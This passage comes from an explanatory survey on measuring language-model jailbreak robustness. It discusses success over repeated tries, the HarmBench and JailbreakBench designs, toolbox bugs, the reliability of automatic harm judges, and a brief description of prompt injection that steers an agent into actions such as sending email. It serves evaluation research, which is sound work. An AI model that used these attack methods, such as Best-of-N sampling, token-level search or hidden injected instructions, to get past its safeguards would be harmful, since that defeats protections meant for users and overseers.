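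An attacker who alters an image must not change its correct label, but a jailbreak has no such constraint, because the model should not produce the harmful content whatever the input is. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) therefore describes the attacker's task as writing an input from scratch, with every possible input allowed.

### A budget counted in tries

Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdversariaLLM* that text has no natural counterpart to a norm budget, which limits the size of a change. A benchmark for language models therefore needs another way to give every attacker the same resources. It can limit effort, most simply measured by the number of tries. Tries matter because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

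If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A model that fails on 1% of tries looks nearly safe in a one-try test, but an attacker with 100 tries will probably succeed. To keep the attacker's chance of success at 1% over 100 tries, the developer must cut the failure rate per try to about 0.01%.

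The formula applies to a single request, not to an average over many. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the rest, while another complies with every request 20% of the time. Both score 20% with one try, but with 50 tries per request, the first still scores 20% and the second almost 100%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this effect in two of Meta's Llama 2 models. Making the word choice more random left the one-try success rate near 20% at most settings but raised the success rate over 49 tries, because more requests now had a small chance of succeeding.

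Published comparisons have mixed success rates for one try with success rates for many. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper that reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, whereas the older one drew only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the 58-point gap does not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different programs to judge the responses, but a new attack that gets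 many tries should have to beat repeating the unaltered request.

A benchmark should therefore report a success rate together with the number of tries per request, the rule for counting a success, the randomness setting, the length of the responses and the computation used. Beyer and colleagues record queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations, and they measure the work of finding an input separately from that of generating responses to it. Some attacks need long preparation and then a single response, while others need almost no preparation but thousands of responses. A service that suspends accounts after repeated refusals would hinder the second kind much more.

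### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

As in image research, benchmarks for language models need shared code because scores from different programs are not comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. Nobody had standardised how much text the model may generate before its response is scored, and this setting alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. Two benchmarks from 2024 standardised such details, one by Mazeika and colleagues and the other, *JailbreakBench*, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues.

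| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510, of which 110 come with a picture | 100 |
| Harmless requests for comparison | None | 100, matched by topic |
| Length of response | 512 tokens (word fragments) | 150 tokens by default |
| Randomness in the response | None | None |
| Judging program | A Llama 2 model trained for the task | Llama 3 70B with fixed instructions |
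| Attack code | 18 methods | Left to the attacker |

HarmBench reserves 410 of its requests for the final test, and developers of attacks and defences may tune only on the other 100. Chao and colleagues standardised the testing of defences but not attack code, because they expected good attackers to adapt to each defence. Their leaderboard reuses RobustBench's code.

These fixed settings make scores comparable within each benchmark but not between the two, because their response lengths and judges differ. Switching off randomness makes a test easier to repeat, but neither benchmark's standard setting then measures what an attacker gains by repeating a request.

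The harmless requests serve the same purpose as clean accuracy. A model that refuses everything would have a perfect attack success rate of 0% but be useless. Llama 2 resisted three of JailbreakBench's four initial attacks almost completely, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Vicuna, which was much easier to attack, refused only 9%. JailbreakBench flags a model only if it refuses more than 90%, which is very lenient.

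JailbreakBench stores each attack's inputs, responses, verdicts and query counts. Like saved adversarial pictures, these records let others confirm a failure later, which is especially useful when a developer updates a hosted model without notice. However, replaying old inputs on another model is a weak test. One popular handwritten input worked for 90% of the requests on Vicuna and for none on GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had blocked it, but another attack succeeded on 78% of the requests to the same GPT-4 model.

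Query counts also need careful comparison. JailbreakBench lists an average of 25 queries for the best attack on Llama 2 and 256,000 for another attack, but the figure of 25 excludes the queries used to prepare the best attack's starting text.

As with images, averaging over attacks understates how vulnerable a model is. The four attacks on Llama 2 succeeded on 0%, 0%, 3% and 90% of the requests. The average is 23%, but an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on at least 90%. HarmBench ranks models by their average over attacks, even though every model it tested did badly against at least one. Ranking them by their worst result would be more informative, and HarmBench's data would allow it.

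A request can also be invalid, like a picture that no longer shows its labelled class. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten on political activities. Answering would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Two were clearly allowed and seven were borderline, so a model that answers any of the other nine has not necessarily failed. HarmBench's designers tried to exclude requests that many people would make for good reasons. They also found that a search engine could answer about half of the requests they sampled from each of two older sets, but none of the sampled HarmBench requests that come with their own background text.

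Researchers were still building on HarmBench's data in 2026. The evidence that developers report results on HarmBench or JailbreakBench is older and more limited. Chao and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 1.5 team used JailbreakBench's requests in 2024, but that is weak evidence of what developers report for the models of late 2026.

### What the newer toolboxes found

AdversariaLLM, released in November 2025, combines 12 attacks with several sets of requests. A companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judging programs and warns users when their settings differ from those in the original papers. While building the two, Beyer and colleagues found faults in existing tools that resemble those in image libraries. Correcting how the software converts text into tokens raised one attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models, although the model weights, requests and algorithm stayed the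 same.

Some attack programs search over tokens directly and can arrive at a sequence that no typed text would produce. An attacker who can only send text could never use such a sequence, so counting it as a success is like accepting an image outside the perturbation budget. Older tools missed some of these sequences because they checked only part of the input. Checking the whole conversation revealed more of them in 94% of 3,000 attack runs, although these additional sequences made up only about 2% of the candidates.

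How a model is run can also change its responses. Software often processes several inputs together to save time, and if their lengths differ, the responses can change even with randomness switched off. For one Llama 3.1 model, only 19% of the responses from the standard code matched those from inputs processed one at a time. AdversariaLLM's own code raised this to 71%. Some models' input formats also insert the current date, so the same test may give a different result later. AdversariaLLM saves the exact tokens the model received so that later users can detect the change.

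Beyer and colleagues concede that earlier toolboxes had limited uptake, as new papers often came with their own code. They expect more success with judging programs, which are easier to share. As with image libraries, withstanding a toolbox's attacks is only a minimum requirement for a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive testing has overturned published claims about language-model defences too.

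### How well automatic judges agree with people

People help decide which changes to an image are small enough to allow, and for jailbreaks they decide whether the response is harmful. Because an attack can produce thousands of responses, benchmarks leave nearly all of this judging to a program. The measured agreement of HarmBench's judge with people depends heavily on the responses used to test it. The table includes results from Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, and from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

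| Who tested HarmBench's judge | Responses | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Their own validation set | 93.2% |
| Gao | 596 from HarmBench's validation data | 90.1% |
| Chao and colleagues | 300, including 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones | 78.3% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Gemma 27B's responses to unaltered requests | 58% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests | 45% |

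The last two figures are close to the 50% that guessing would give, but they don't mean that judges fail on half of all responses. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. They then balanced the sample so that half of the responses were harmful by human judgement. The result applies to the hard cases, though these are the ones that decide an attack's score. Of the 6,642 flagged responses, people considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round, but the counts are clear.)

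Even the three experts who labelled responses for JailbreakBench agreed only about 95% of the time. The benchmark's own judge matched their majority verdict on 90.7% of the full test set, so its agreement on that set was not far below what one could expect from a person.

A high agreement rate can also be mostly due to chance if nearly all the responses are of one kind. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that the judge Llama Guard agreed with people on 79.2% of the responses from each of two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. After correction for chance, using the same kind of κ that measures error consistency, agreement was only 0.12 for Qwen3-8B and 0.34 for GPT-4.1-mini, but 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B. Benchmark designers should therefore check the judge separately on each model.

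Using several judges does not solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found types of request on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Developers can also optimise against a judge, as they can against a fixed attack suite. JailbreakBench therefore forbids entrants to use its judge while developing an attack or defence, and HarmBench uses separate judges for development and final testing.

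The human standard also has limits. HarmBench counts a response as harmful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote would not run. This separates the model's willingness from its ability and means raters don't have to make technical assessments that non-experts would struggle to make. But as a result, the attack success rate doesn't measure how much real harm an attacker could do.

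### How judge errors move a score

Let α be the true share of harmful responses, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. For one response per request, the expected score is

$$r=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both produce harmful responses half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, the judge flags 76% of harmful responses (*t* = 0.76) and 16% of harmless ones (*f* = 0.16), so it reports an attack success rate of 46%. On the second, it flags 90% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones, so it reports 60%. The second system looks less safe even though the two are equally safe, and the judge's overall accuracy can't reveal this bias because it is the same on both.

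A common correction is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. Gao recommends this for HarmBench's judge, which had a precision of 83.5% and caught 97.4% of harmful responses. The correction can fail badly on a safer model. About 45% of Gao's responses were harmful, and his figures imply that the judge flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If only 5% of a model's responses were harmful, the same judge would report

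$$0.974\times 0.05+0.16\times 0.95\approx 20\%.$$

Multiplying by 0.835 gives 17%, still more than three times the true rate. Precision falls when harmful responses are rare, because the false alarms then outnumber them. Solving the earlier formula for α avoids this:

$$\alpha=\frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

This gives the correct 5%, provided that *t* and *f* were measured on the same model and attack.

False alarms distort results most when the attacker gets many tries. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently of one another. If a benchmark allows 100 tries per request and counts any flagged response as a success, it will report a 63% success rate. Best-of-N, an attack that relies on repeated sampling, made up to 10,000 tries per request in tests by Schwinn and colleagues. In one comparison, the researchers found that it had the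 highest success rate of all the attacks before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that at least one is really harmful. For a benchmark, having people check a random sample of the flagged responses would provide better evidence and would also give the precision for that model and attack. To estimate *t*, people would have to label some of the unflagged responses too.

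### Is robustness getting harder to measure?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks and defences has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Harm has no formal definition, and the attacker has no fixed limits and may even retrain the model in some threat models. Without a bounded set of attacks, developers cannot prove robustness as they can for an image classifier. Automatic search for attacks is also weaker because text consists of separate tokens, for which gradients are a poorer guide than they are for pixels. Scores depend on a fallible judge, and hosted models can change between tests. Rando, Zhang and colleagues warn that another decade may bring no meaningful progress, since researchers have not solved even norm-bounded robustness in a decade.

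On images, programs find much better attacks than people do by hand, but Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that human experts often found the strongest attacks on language models. At that time, a benchmark that ran only automatic attacks would often have missed the strongest ones. This may be changing, since *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents now improve attack algorithms themselves.

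The strongest reply to the pessimistic view is that robustness within a norm budget was never the real problem. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. On this view, the work is harder now because researchers are finally studying what attackers actually do. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real vulnerability is worthwhile even if nobody can define harm precisely, but for scientific progress they recommend smaller problems with formal definitions.

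The reply justifies studying unrestricted attacks, but it doesn't help compare two defences. One harmful response is enough to show that a model can fail. To show that one defence is better than another, researchers need to test both with the same requests and the same attacker effort, using a judge whose error rate on each is known.

Others object that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues respond that this may be progress on average cases, while most models still fail under a determined attack. Their response seems too dismissive of partial gains. Reducing the chance of failure per try from 1% to 0.1% does not make a model safe in the worst case, but an attacker then needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. A benchmark can measure this gain if it reports results at several limits on the number of tries.

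Some of the new problems also have clear criteria for success. HarmBench checks for copied text with a program that compares the response with the copyrighted work, so no judge has to interpret the response. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The attacker often wants the model to take a specific action, such as sending an email, and in a simulated workplace a program can check whether the model did so and whether it still completed the user's task. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that such tests measure success precisely, but add that new tasks are expensive to build and that the simulations may not resemble real use.
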